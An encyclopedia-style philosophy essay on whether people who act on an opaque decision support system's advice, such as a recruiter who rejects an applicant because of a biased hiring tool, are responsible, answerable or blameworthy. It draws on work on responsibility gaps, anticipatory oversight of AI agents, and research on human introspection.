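# Responsibility for decisions made on a machine's advice

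## A person decides on a machine's advice

Responsibility for decisions made on a machine's advice is a subject in moral philosophy, and closely related questions arise in law and software design. It concerns people who have the authority to decide something about someone else, such as a prison sentence, a benefit or a job, and who rely partly on a computer's output without being able to trace how it was produced. If the decision turns out to be wrong or unjust, the person affected will want to know who answers for it. Often the person who signed it can say only that the system advised it. Philosophers disagree about whether the signer is responsible, and about what "responsible" should mean in such a case.

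A decision support system gives a score, ranking or recommendation that a person uses to make a decision. Under full automation, the output takes effect without anyone deciding the individual case. The same hiring software could do either, by passing a recommendation to a recruiter or by discarding applications itself. There are also settings in between. MITRE, an American research organisation, cites a five-level scale from work on aviation that places decision support one step above no automation. Decision support systems are older than current AI. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, dates the first ones to the 1960s. Later examples in the paper include COMPAS, which American courts have consulted on the risk that an offender will reoffend; VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk of repeated gender-based violence; and Lavender and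 Maven, two military systems that supply targeting recommendations.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve a system's output before it takes effect. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) contrasts this with a human on the loop, who supervises a system that carries on unless someone intervenes. Both terms describe formal power over the output. A clerk who approves four hundred recommendations a day without opening a file is still a human in the loop, though the law may apply a stricter test of involvement.

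An opaque system is one whose users cannot find out why it gave a particular output. Most opacity today comes from machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numerical weights until the system's outputs fit past examples. The resulting system has no hand-written list of rules to read. Wood and Rebera distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could in theory work through it, but it is too big or its makers replace it too often. It is opaque in principle if neither users nor developers can understand it. They judge virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets to be opaque in both ways.

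Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls it shallow when it affects only the people subject to a decision, as when a bank refuses someone a credit card and will not tell them why, although it could find out. In the standard "black box" case, the experts do not know either, and in the deep case they could not find out, whatever they tried. For someone deciding on a system's advice, the more practical question is whether they themselves can find out the reasons for it before they approve the decision.

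### Herbert and April

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) describe Herbert, a personnel manager who made hiring decisions competently and responsibly before his company adopted a decision support system. He still makes them, with the system's output as one source of support. April, a Black woman, applies for an important management post, and Herbert excludes her because the system recommends it. The recommendation results from the system's bias against Black female applicants. Herbert does not know this. The system is accredited, he has good grounds for believing it free of such faults, and he has no explanation of the recommendation that might have revealed the bias.

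In a fully automated version of the story, the system ranks April last and drops her from the process. Herbert's presence ought to make a difference, but it is hard to say what that difference is.

### Three senses of responsibility

People sometimes say that ice on a road was responsible for a crash, meaning only that it caused the crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets this causal sense aside, because a young child can bring about an outcome and still lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguished three conceptions of moral responsibility. A decision is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's judgement or values. The person is answerable for it when others can fittingly ask them for their reasons, and accountable when others can fittingly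 blame, praise or sanction them.

A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A standard illustration is Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raised him to be the same sort of man. JoJo is cruel and glad to be. His cruelty fully expresses his values, so it is attributable to him, but Wolf argues that his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong and that blaming him may therefore be unfair. Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker in a paper also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects this division and defends a unified account. Philosophers known as attributionists likewise hold that a person can be held to account for any action that reflects their evaluative judgements. If they are right, the main question about Herbert is whether the rejection reflected any such judgement of his.

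Suppose first that there is no system. In Kozlovski's version, Herbert interviews the candidates, ranks them and signs off on the choice. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds him responsible. The panel might mean that the rejection shows Herbert to be someone who discriminates (attributability), that he is the one who owes an explanation (answerability), or that he knew enough and had enough control to deserve blame (accountability). When a recruiter acts alone on his own prejudice, all three would normally apply, so the word "responsible" can cover them all.

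With the system back in the case, Kozlovski answers no to all three questions about Herbert's responsibility. The exclusion does not come from any of Herbert's value commitments, so it would be very unfair to call him a racist because of it. He can explain why he followed the recommendation but not why the system produced it, which makes him something like a messenger. He also lacked the knowledge that blame requires.

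These answers concern responsibility for the discrimination, and they look less secure for the rejection. One act can be described in several ways, and Baum and colleagues use this familiar idea to say that Herbert may be responsible for rejecting April without being responsible for discriminating against her. April can surely ask him why he rejected her, since he did it. Her question is fair even if "The system recommended it" may be a poor reply. Attributability divides in a similar way, since the decision to rely on the system was Herbert's own judgement even if the verdict on April was not.

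### What a responsible person must know and control

Philosophers usually set two conditions on accountability. The control condition requires that the person could guide what happened, and the epistemic condition requires that they knew, or could have known, what they were doing and why it mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

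On the influential account of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person controls an action if the process that led to it was their own and was responsive to reasons, even if they could not have acted differently. Someone under hypnosis fails this test because they would have done the same thing whatever the reasons against it. Herbert seems to pass, since nobody forced him and he could have reread April's file or kept her in the running. Baum and colleagues raise one doubt but do not pursue it: a recruiter who cannot find out the reasons behind a recommendation cannot respond to those reasons.

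Herbert has more trouble meeting the epistemic condition. The encyclopedia illustrates this condition with John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, so that she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John would seem to need awareness of the action itself under a suitable description, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to him. If he thought the button was a light switch, he lacked the first and therefore the second and third. Herbert knows that he is rejecting an applicant, that she will lose her chance of the post, and that he could decide otherwise, but he does not know that he is discriminating. Some philosophers require a belief that the act is wrong, while others require only a belief about the features that make it wrong. Herbert has neither belief, so this dispute does not help settle his case. Baum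 and colleagues conclude that he is not accountable for the discrimination.

Ignorance excuses a person only when it is not their own fault. If John had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would say that his mistake about the button no longer excuses him. Baum and colleagues include the accreditation in their case so that Herbert's ignorance is not his fault. But if a colleague had warned Herbert the month before that the system kept turning down Black women with strong records, his ignorance would start to look like negligence.

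### The gap a person was supposed to fill

Without Herbert, it would be hard to find anyone who meets both conditions. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the general problem. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave. An operator who runs it within that specification accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from it. This division fails when a machine keeps learning while in use, because neither party can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. A responsibility gap is a harm of this sort, for which it seems someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions. Putting a person in the loop seems the obvious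 remedy. That person sees the recommendation before it takes effect and can refuse it, so there is one identifiable candidate for direct responsibility. April need not search among developers, accreditors and managers, each of whom contributed a little and none of whom may have been able to foresee the result. Matthias considered this remedy for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. He called it trivial and set it aside, because the system was meant for places where no expert was available to check it, whereas decision support is used by an expert who can.

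Presence alone may not be enough, however. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) treat genuine moral responsibility as the reason for having human oversight. In *Don't blame me*, they point out that a support system that removes dangerous options also weakens the overseer's causal part in the outcome, in the extreme case leaving the overseer as a scapegoat. Wood and Rebera add that the person may understand the system badly, be too slow to intervene, or fall into automation bias, the tendency to go along with automated output. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises the subtler worry that a system can shape an operator's judgement by shifting their attention and confidence, even while the operator keeps full formal authority. Baum and colleagues also regard the human in the loop as only a candidate for responsibility, and argue that Herbert would need an explanation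 of the recommendation to become more than that.

### Explaining, justifying and reporting a motive

April wants Herbert to answer the question "why?". Müller observes that people who ask this about a decision against them want a justification in terms of reasons, not only a causal explanation. But "reason" has several meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes using the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason, the consideration on which he acted, is her supposed infidelity. He has no justifying reason, because a justifying reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, and she was faithful. A third kind of reason, the fact that he believed she was unfaithful, explains the killing.

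In Herbert's case, a bias against Black women explains the system's output. A justifying reason would be a fact that counted in favour of rejecting April, and the bias provides no such fact. Herbert could truthfully give his motivating reason by saying that he followed the recommendation of an accredited system.

So an explanation can be complete and accurate without justifying anything. In April's case, a good explanation would show that the recommendation had no merit. An honest report of a motive does not guarantee a justification either, because people can act sincerely on considerations that do not support what they do.

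Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable but false belief can justify an action, and this affects how harshly to judge Herbert. Bernard Williams imagined someone who orders a gin and tonic, receives a glass of petrol, and reasonably takes it for gin. Perspectivists say that this person has a justifying reason to drink, because people's reasons depend on what they believe. Objectivists reply that only the facts matter, and that the drinker is at most rational. On the perspectivist view, Herbert's well-founded trust in the system might justify the rejection. The definition of a justifying reason as a fact fits the objectivist view, but it does not settle the question, because the system's accreditation is also a fact, and someone could argue that it counted in favour of following the advice.

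Whether Herbert is responsible for what happened to April depends on what he knew and controlled when he decided, and on which sense of "responsible" is meant. Whether he can *take* responsibility is a separate question. Taking responsibility means accepting duties he might not otherwise have had, to answer for the decision and make amends. Once the bias came to light, he could tell April how her application failed, apologise, and press the company to reconsider her, even if nobody could fairly blame him. He could also undertake in advance to answer for whatever he signs, though it is less clear what that undertaking is worth if he cannot say, when he signs, why the system advised against her.

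## Whether responsibility requires being able to give reasons

Herbert cannot tell April why the system advised against her. A short argument leads from that fact to the conclusion that he is not responsible for rejecting her. Put generally, it has four steps:

1. To be responsible for a decision is to be answerable for it.
2. To be answerable for a decision is to be able to give the reasons on which one decided.
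3. Someone who followed the output of an opaque system has no such reasons to give.
4. So that person is not responsible for the decision.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "reasons" means the same thing throughout. Kozlovski comes close to the last two steps by treating Herbert as a messenger who lacks adequate reasons for the rejection. If the argument is right, Herbert is not to blame, whether or not he was careful or the advice was any good. A judge who reached the right sentence by following an opaque risk score would likewise get no credit for it.

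### Responsibility as answerability

The best-known support for the first premise comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon held that people are responsible for their "judgement-sensitive" attitudes, which in a rational person change when that person's view of what justifies them changes. Unlike a headache, the belief that April is underqualified is judgement-sensitive, because someone who holds it should drop it on learning that her record is excellent. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) defines answering for an attitude or an action as offering reasons that at least purport to justify it.

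Angela Smith developed Scanlon's idea into the view she defends in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. On her view, a person is responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to their evaluative judgements, and being responsible for it means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. Asking someone why they are short can only be a request for a cause, but it makes sense to ask people to justify many of their unintentional omissions, since what they notice and forget tends to reflect what they think important. Smith holds that moral blame always carries at least an implicit demand for justification, so it makes no sense to blame a person for something that reflects no judgement of theirs.

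Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, read Scanlon and Smith as reducing all responsibility to attributability. Smith disputes that reading. The difference matters for Herbert because observers could determine whether the rejection expressed his values without hearing from him, whereas answerability involves an exchange in which he has to reply. Scanlon's support for the premise has weakened. Smith notes that Scanlon's later work no longer ties moral criticism to a demand for justification.

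In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2013) tries to explain why answerability should be the basic form of responsibility. People are responsible for their dog's misbehaviour or their car's worn-out brakes because such things fall within their jurisdiction, meaning that others can rightly expect them to control these things through their intentional actions. Responsibility for the intentional actions themselves must have a different basis, because controlling them in this way would take further intentional actions, and so on without end. Hieronymi proposes that to do something intentionally is to settle for oneself the question of whether to do it. The answer reveals what the person finds worth doing, which is what others assess when they hold someone responsible. It also makes sense to ask anyone who has settled a question for the reasons, if any, that settled it, so responsibility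 and answerability have the same source.

### Cases in which the three senses separate

Shoemaker's 2011 paper challenged this approach. In one of his examples, a serial killer's mother cannot stop caring about her son although she judges him worthless. Her love reflects on her as a person, but Shoemaker thinks it rests on no reasons, so there is no point in demanding any. The love would be attributable to her, but she would not be answerable for it. Smith answers that the mother does have reasons, which lie in her history with her son. A woman who had given him up at birth would presumably feel nothing similar. Smith also thinks that Shoemaker's test for attributability is too broad. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a great deal of what a sufferer does, yet most people would not hold the sufferer responsible for it. Smith concedes that examples like the mother's cannot settle the dispute.

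Shoemaker separates answerability from accountability with two stories about a marriage. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary despite years of hints that she would like something else, and she is disappointed in him. In the other, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker takes George to be answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith takes him to be answerable in both, and to have behaved much worse in the second. If Martha finally lost her temper about the carnations, George's conduct would be the same as before, so her anger could not have given him a new kind of responsibility.

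Talbert (2016) reviews Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, which develops the theory further. Attributability concerns the quality of a person's character, answerability the quality of their judgement, and accountability their regard for other people. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be poor at moral judgement, which makes criticising her judgement less fitting. She may still be fully able to feel what she has done to someone, in which case anger at her is fitting and she would be accountable without being answerable.

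If Shoemaker is right about her, the first premise is false, because she is responsible in the sense that licenses blame but is not answerable. It is less clear how much this helps anyone who wants to hold Herbert responsible, since she lacks a capacity and he lacks only information. Shoemaker's theory does change the conclusion. Someone who accepts the other premises could infer only that Herbert is not answerable for rejecting April, and would have to ask separately whether the rejection showed a bad character or a lack of regard for her.

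Shoemaker also sets a higher standard for answerability than Smith does. As Talbert explains it, an answerable person must be able to say why they did one thing instead of another, and so must be able to see the reasons on both sides. Herbert can compare following the system with ignoring it, but if he simply followed it, he never compared April with the other candidates.

### Owing an answer and having one

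The second premise is more doubtful than the first, because the philosophers who did most to defend the first do not accept the second. Hieronymi borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe the idea that the question "Why are you doing that?" does not always apply. Someone asked how much money is in their pocket can answer "None", but "I have no pockets" rejects the question. Similarly, "For no particular reason" answers the question of why someone acted, whereas "I didn't know I was doing it" rejects it. A person can therefore be answerable for an action without having a reason to give. Smith adds that the person need not have consciously reflected on their reasons or remember them, but there must have been some, and it must be reasonable to expect the person to defend them.

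On this view, a person is answerable when it is fitting to demand reasons from them, whether or not they can give any. A club treasurer who has thrown away the receipts still owes the members an account of their money, and being unable to give one is a further fault rather than an excuse.

Kozlovski works with a different idea, that the answerable person is the one in a position to explain or justify what happened. This idea has some merit, because it seems unfair to demand reasons from someone who has no way of giving them and then hold the failure against them.

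Part of the disagreement is about what answerability is for. It can make sense to ask someone for reasons they have no duty to give. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, describe someone who has acted cruelly but has no duty to justify herself, perhaps because she should be attending to something more important. Smith can accept this, since the demand for reasons need only make sense in principle. The complaint about unfairness is strongest later, when others want to hold a poor answer, or silence, against the person who was asked.

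### Herbert and the clerk

Hieronymi's test supports the earlier distinction between rejecting April and discriminating against her. Herbert is answerable for rejecting her because he settled the question of whether to do so. He can refuse the question of why he discriminated against her, because he did not know he was doing so.

Herbert can even reply that an accredited system advised against her. This is a problem for the third premise, that people who follow opaque systems have no reasons to give. The accreditation is a reason to trust the system, and it would favour following the advice whatever the facts about April. April presumably wants a reason about her case, drawn from facts such as her work record. If any sincere motivating reason counts, the third premise is false, because Herbert has one. The premise may be true of him if only reasons about the case count, but then the second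 premise is much harder to believe. It would imply that a patient who takes a tablet because the doctor said so is not answerable for taking it, and that an experienced nurse who judges well but can't say how is not answerable for her judgements. Whether a system's reliability is a good enough reason to turn someone down is a separate question, and Herbert can be answerable either way.

Suppose April asks Herbert what was wrong with her application, and he has no answer. If responsibility requires only that the question be a fitting one to ask him, his silence is a failing, since he had the authority to turn people down and should have known why he was using it. If it also requires that he could have answered, the result depends on what he was unable to do. He could not find out how the system reached its recommendation, but he could have read April's file and formed his own view, or refused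 to reject her until he had one. This excuses him from explaining why the system ranked her low, but not obviously from explaining why he turned her down. He would have more of an excuse if the company had forbidden him to depart from the recommendations.

Suppose a clerk approves four hundred recommendations a day without reading them. One approval stops a man's disability benefit, and when he asks why, the clerk can tell him nothing about his case. The machine's opacity has little to do with this, because the clerk would know just as little if a colleague had written the recommendations by hand. If being unable to give reasons always removed answerability, the clerk would escape it by not reading, while a more conscientious clerk who read the file and misjudged it would have to answer. Anyone who thinks it is unfair to demand the impossible must therefore add that being unable to give reasons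 excuses people only if they did not bring the inability on themselves.

The clerk's case is also awkward for Hieronymi's account. The clerk settled whether to sign but, not knowing what the file contained, arguably never settled whether to stop this man's benefit. The clerk might then legitimately refuse the man's question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that." Jurisdiction is a better ground for holding the clerk responsible. The files are the clerk's to deal with, as the dog is its owner's, and Hieronymi allows that people can be open to criticism for neglect they did not intend.

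Responsibility also depends on working conditions. A clerk who has to process four hundred files in an eight-hour day has seventy-two seconds for each, which is too little to read them properly. If a manager set that quota, a good part of the man's complaint belongs with the manager, but the clerk should still admit to the man that nobody had looked at his case.

So the four-step argument fails as it stands. A person who cannot give reasons about the case may still have to answer for the decision. Their inability can make it unfair to blame them for answering badly, but only if it was not their fault.

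### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Judging whether an inability was someone's own fault usually requires looking at what they did earlier. A driver too drunk to brake has no control at the moment of the collision, but people still blame the driver because the driver chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing, a term Baum and colleagues credit to Fischer and Ravizza. Tracing also applies to missing knowledge. Ignorance is culpable when it comes from doing too little to stay informed, and the person's responsibility for the result is then indirect.

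The clerk's ignorance results directly from a habit of not opening files. Herbert's case involves several choices, including his decision not to reread April's file, his general practice of following recommendations and, if he had a say in it, the purchase of the system. The accreditation is meant to clear him of fault in all of these, but somebody else may still be at fault. Baum and colleagues suggest that if Herbert did not know that such systems can be biased, whoever should have prepared him for the job may be indirectly responsible.

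Responsibility can't be traced to an earlier choice if nobody could have foreseen the error when that choice was made. Baum and colleagues use this point mainly to argue against blaming developers and the companies that buy their systems, but it applies equally to a careful user. A thoroughly tested system can still go wrong when a case has an unusual combination of features. People testing for bias often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and overall statistics may look normal even when a system disadvantages women. Even if someone had foreseen every error, there might be nobody to blame, because the system could be the least biased one anyone can build and still treat a few applicants unfairly.

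It is hard to say how specific the foresight has to be. Herbert could not have predicted that the system would mistreat April, but nobody excuses a drunk driver for being unable to predict which pedestrian he would hit. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, Herbert probably could have done so, since it is well known that hiring software can be biased. But by that standard alone, too many people would be to blame. Anyone who consults a colleague or a reference book can foresee that the source will sometimes be wrong, and is not to blame for every resulting mistake. The relevant difference seems to be that the driver had no good reason to take the risk, whereas it may have been sensible for Herbert to rely on an accredited system. Tracing therefore makes Herbert blameworthy only if he was careless to rely on the system, given what he could have found out about it.

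Even when tracing succeeds, it gives April only Herbert's reasons for using the system, although she asked about her application.

### Answering for an agenda set in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) look for something that an overseer could always be expected to explain. Baum was also one of the philosophers who devised the Herbert case. The paper is about AI agents, which pursue a goal through many actions without a person approving each output. Its main example is the head of a research group whose agent manages her correspondence, drafting routine replies and declining meetings, and handles dozens of items an hour. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of delegating, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she might see a problem too late.

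Under the proposal, she writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on its actions, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Suppose each refusal of a meeting looks reasonable by itself, but over a week most of the refusals go to students asking for supervision, and a student complains.

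The head of the group owes the student an answer. She might justify the pattern by showing that the agenda was adequate and that urgent commitments rightly came first. Or she might excuse it by admitting that the agenda should have treated supervision differently and showing that she could not reasonably have known this. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. She still owes the student an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed, because she only has to be able to explain the agenda, which she wrote herself.

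Baum, Kiener and colleagues go further and say she owes an answer even if her agenda was faultless and the harm unforeseeable. Shoemaker would deny this. On his account, as they describe it, people are answerable only if they had the opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did, and a person with no policy to revise has nothing to answer for. Baum, Kiener and colleagues reply that the opportunity can come earlier, because someone who takes precautions against a type of harm is already responding to the reasons against it.

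The reply comes from Maximilian Kiener, one of the four authors, who discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). The driver caused the death, and anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against such accidents. Kiener thinks those two facts are enough to make the driver answerable to the parents. The driver may not dismiss the death as bad luck and must tell them what happened and what care he took, though sometimes an acknowledgement or an apology is enough. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to act on becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and did not, should take them tomorrow. Kiener offers the account as the best explanation of what the driver owes and does not claim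 to have proved it.

A sceptic can agree that the driver owes the parents all this and still doubt that this makes him answerable in the first premise's sense. Smith and Hieronymi tie responsibility to the judgements that a person's conduct reveals, and a blameless accident reveals no judgement about the child. An apology also gives no reason for what happened. One might also think that the driver ought to take on these duties, rather than that he already has them.

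An agenda would partly help someone in Herbert's position. Before the system ranked anyone, he could have written down what the post required and which rejections he would review himself, and he could defend those choices later. But he decides individual cases, and April is asking about hers. An agenda that put work experience first would not tell her why a candidate with plenty of it ranked so low, although it would give her a standard to hold the result against. Baum, Kiener and colleagues also acknowledge that agendas and inspection records may become a formality that satisfies a regulator while the overseer controls very little. They think organisations should put off using a system that cannot meet their conditions for proper oversight.

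In the 2022 paper on Herbert, Baum and colleagues objected to settling for answers. They granted that it would do April some good if someone could give reasons for the decision and regret it, but they thought a victim of discrimination should also be able to fittingly resent someone and call for sanctions. If Herbert's agenda had been sound and his ignorance blameless, April would have a claim to an answer from him under the 2026 account, but she might still have nobody to blame.

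## People who cannot explain their own decisions

Some people decide well but cannot say why, and others sincerely give reasons that had little to do with their choice. A recruiter working without a system might therefore have been unable to tell April why he rejected her, although she assumes he could have when she questions Herbert. If unaided people often fail to give their real reasons, it may be unfair to demand them only from people who use machines.

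### Deciding well without knowing why

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes this is stealing from Jim's owner and sets out to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it, and he blames his own weakness. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves moral credit. On their journey he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, and this stops him from betraying Jim. Jim's personhood is also what makes betraying him wrong, so Huck acts for the right reason without recognising it as one. If asked to justify himself, he would have said he was behaving badly.

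Arpaly's case depends on the claim that Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, even though his stated beliefs do not recognize it. One could object that Huck is merely fond of Jim, and that fondness might just as easily have led him to do wrong. Arpaly accepts that a right act done on a whim earns no credit. If she is right about Huck, a decision can be attributable to someone who cannot state the reason for it.

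Skilled workers can also be unable to explain their decisions. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but the fire did not respond as he expected. He felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he did not know about. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein argues that the living room was hotter and quieter than a small kitchen fire would have made it, and that experience let the lieutenant notice the mismatch even though he could not name it.

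Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, wrote a paper with Gary Klein in 2009 to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had long practice learning them, with quick and clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein cite James Shanteau's review of expert performance in different occupations, in which livestock judges and test pilots do well but court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts do badly.

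So Herbert might not have done better by trusting his instincts, because a recruiter learns slowly how the people he hired turn out and almost never learns how the people he rejected would have done. But the lieutenant left because of the heat and the quiet in that house, so he had reasons based on the case even though he could not state them. If Herbert just followed the recommendation, he had no such reasons, because nothing in April's record influenced his decision.

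### Giving reasons that were not one's own

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one study, 52 shoppers looked at a row of four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the pair's position, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered.

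In another study, closer to a job interview, students watched a recording of a college teacher with a European accent, who was warm in one version and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating. They insisted that these features had made them dislike him, but his coldness was the cause, since the features were essentially the same in both versions.

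Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by consulting a theory about what would plausibly cause them. These explanations are correct when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. The findings call for some caution because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They also admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

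Choice blindness experiments get people to explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues introduced the method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 120 people chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women, and explained their choice on six trials. On three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had turned down. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the switches went unnoticed at the time and 70% were still unnoticed after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the substituted face had. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues presented the method as the research programme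 that Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article had never produced.

However, people may notice a switch without mentioning it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They showed 41 people colour photographs and switched the chosen picture on eight of 30 trials. Participants pointed out 56% of the switches at the time. Afterwards, they correctly identified 83% of those they had let pass, and their pupils had widened at these switches too. Nine of the ten people who had never mentioned a switch said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original materials, 23 participants later identified only 29% of the switches they had let pass.

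If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the original experiments suggested, but their explanations look no more trustworthy. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong pictures, so they had fluently justified choices they knew, or at least suspected, were not theirs.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot, and then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices themselves. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study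 of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Participants also did better than observers who saw all their choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that participants were not just applying a theory any outsider could have used.

These participants knew from the start that they should attend to how they chose, and the experimenters gave them the list of attributes. A recruiter might report accurately that he gave most weight to experience and still not realise that an applicant's name had made him underrate hers. Professional training may not help much. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the prices on property listings. Estate agents with several years' experience were swayed as much as undergraduates. The students admitted it, but the agents largely denied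 it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) offers a philosophical response to sceptics, arguing that they have been testing the wrong thing because they confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper who says she chose the stockings for their quality may be reporting her motivating reason correctly, even if their position made her think they were better. This distinction would reassure a recruiter more than an applicant. April wants to know whether being a Black woman counted against her, a question about causes that unaided recruiters seem to be bad at answering.

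### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to argue that critics of opaque systems apply a double standard. They think people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are and therefore ask too much of machines. Someone who questions an official's decision wants to know the beliefs and aims behind it, not a description of the official's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of a machine's output should not have to go any deeper. The British Psychological Society has reported a similar argument from researchers who say people only imagine they understand human decision-makers, and who warn that holding a more accurate algorithm to a stricter standard could do harm.

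This argument shows at most that people and machines should meet the same standard, which could mean asking less of machines or more of people. There is also no single human standard to copy, since juries commonly give no reasons for their decisions, while judges usually must.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard for two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should be more transparent than people. There are good reasons to want some difference, but they mostly support stricter testing and do not show that every job applicant needs an explanation of how the system reached its output. An image-reading system may fail on a scan that any doctor would find easy, whereas colleagues know to look for the mistakes a tired doctor makes. A biased hiring product can turn the same person away from every company that buys it,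 while a prejudiced recruiter affects only one company's applicants. Engineers can also redesign a system far more easily than anyone can change how a recruiter judges people, and they need to know what went wrong to do it.

Decision support complicates the debate because the comparison is between a person alone and a person with a system. A contribution to Verfassungsblog proposes keeping the existing human standard of explanation when public officials use AI, so that the agency remains fully responsible however it reached the decision. The standard would then apply to the decision, not the machine. If a company adopted the same rule, Herbert would owe April the same explanation as before the system arrived. He could not excuse himself by saying that unaided recruiters also deceive themselves, since they would owe her an explanation too.

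### Vulnerability in place of knowledge and control

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, draw the more radical conclusion that the epistemic and control conditions are a "red herring" in the debate about responsibility gaps. They cite research suggesting that stereotypes, hunger, fatigue and unnoticed cues affect people's choices, and that the reasons people give afterwards are often invented or incomplete. They acknowledge disputes about how well these findings hold up, but think the challenge is too serious to ignore. They argue that if weak knowledge and control were enough to remove responsibility, it would be hard to make sense of holding anyone responsible for anything.

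Vallor and Vierkant argue that people may still hold each other responsible for decisions they cannot explain. They draw on a view that Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer developed from the work of P. F. Strawson, who began with the emotions through which people hold each other responsible, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. Vargas and McGeer hold that this practice is justified because it makes people more responsive to moral considerations over time. Vallor and Vierkant compare responsible agency to mountain biking, a skill that needs constant upkeep, rather than to a fixed trait such as lactose intolerance. Blame can help maintain the skill even when the person could not have foreseen the harm, provided that they are not helpless to improve.

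This view also widens what counts as an answer. Vallor and Vierkant, like Kiener, think that people can owe an answer without having reasons to give. For example, someone who borrows a friend's car and sees a passing driver scrape it must explain what happened and help with the police report. Depending on the case, a good answer may be an apology, a remedy or a change of behaviour.

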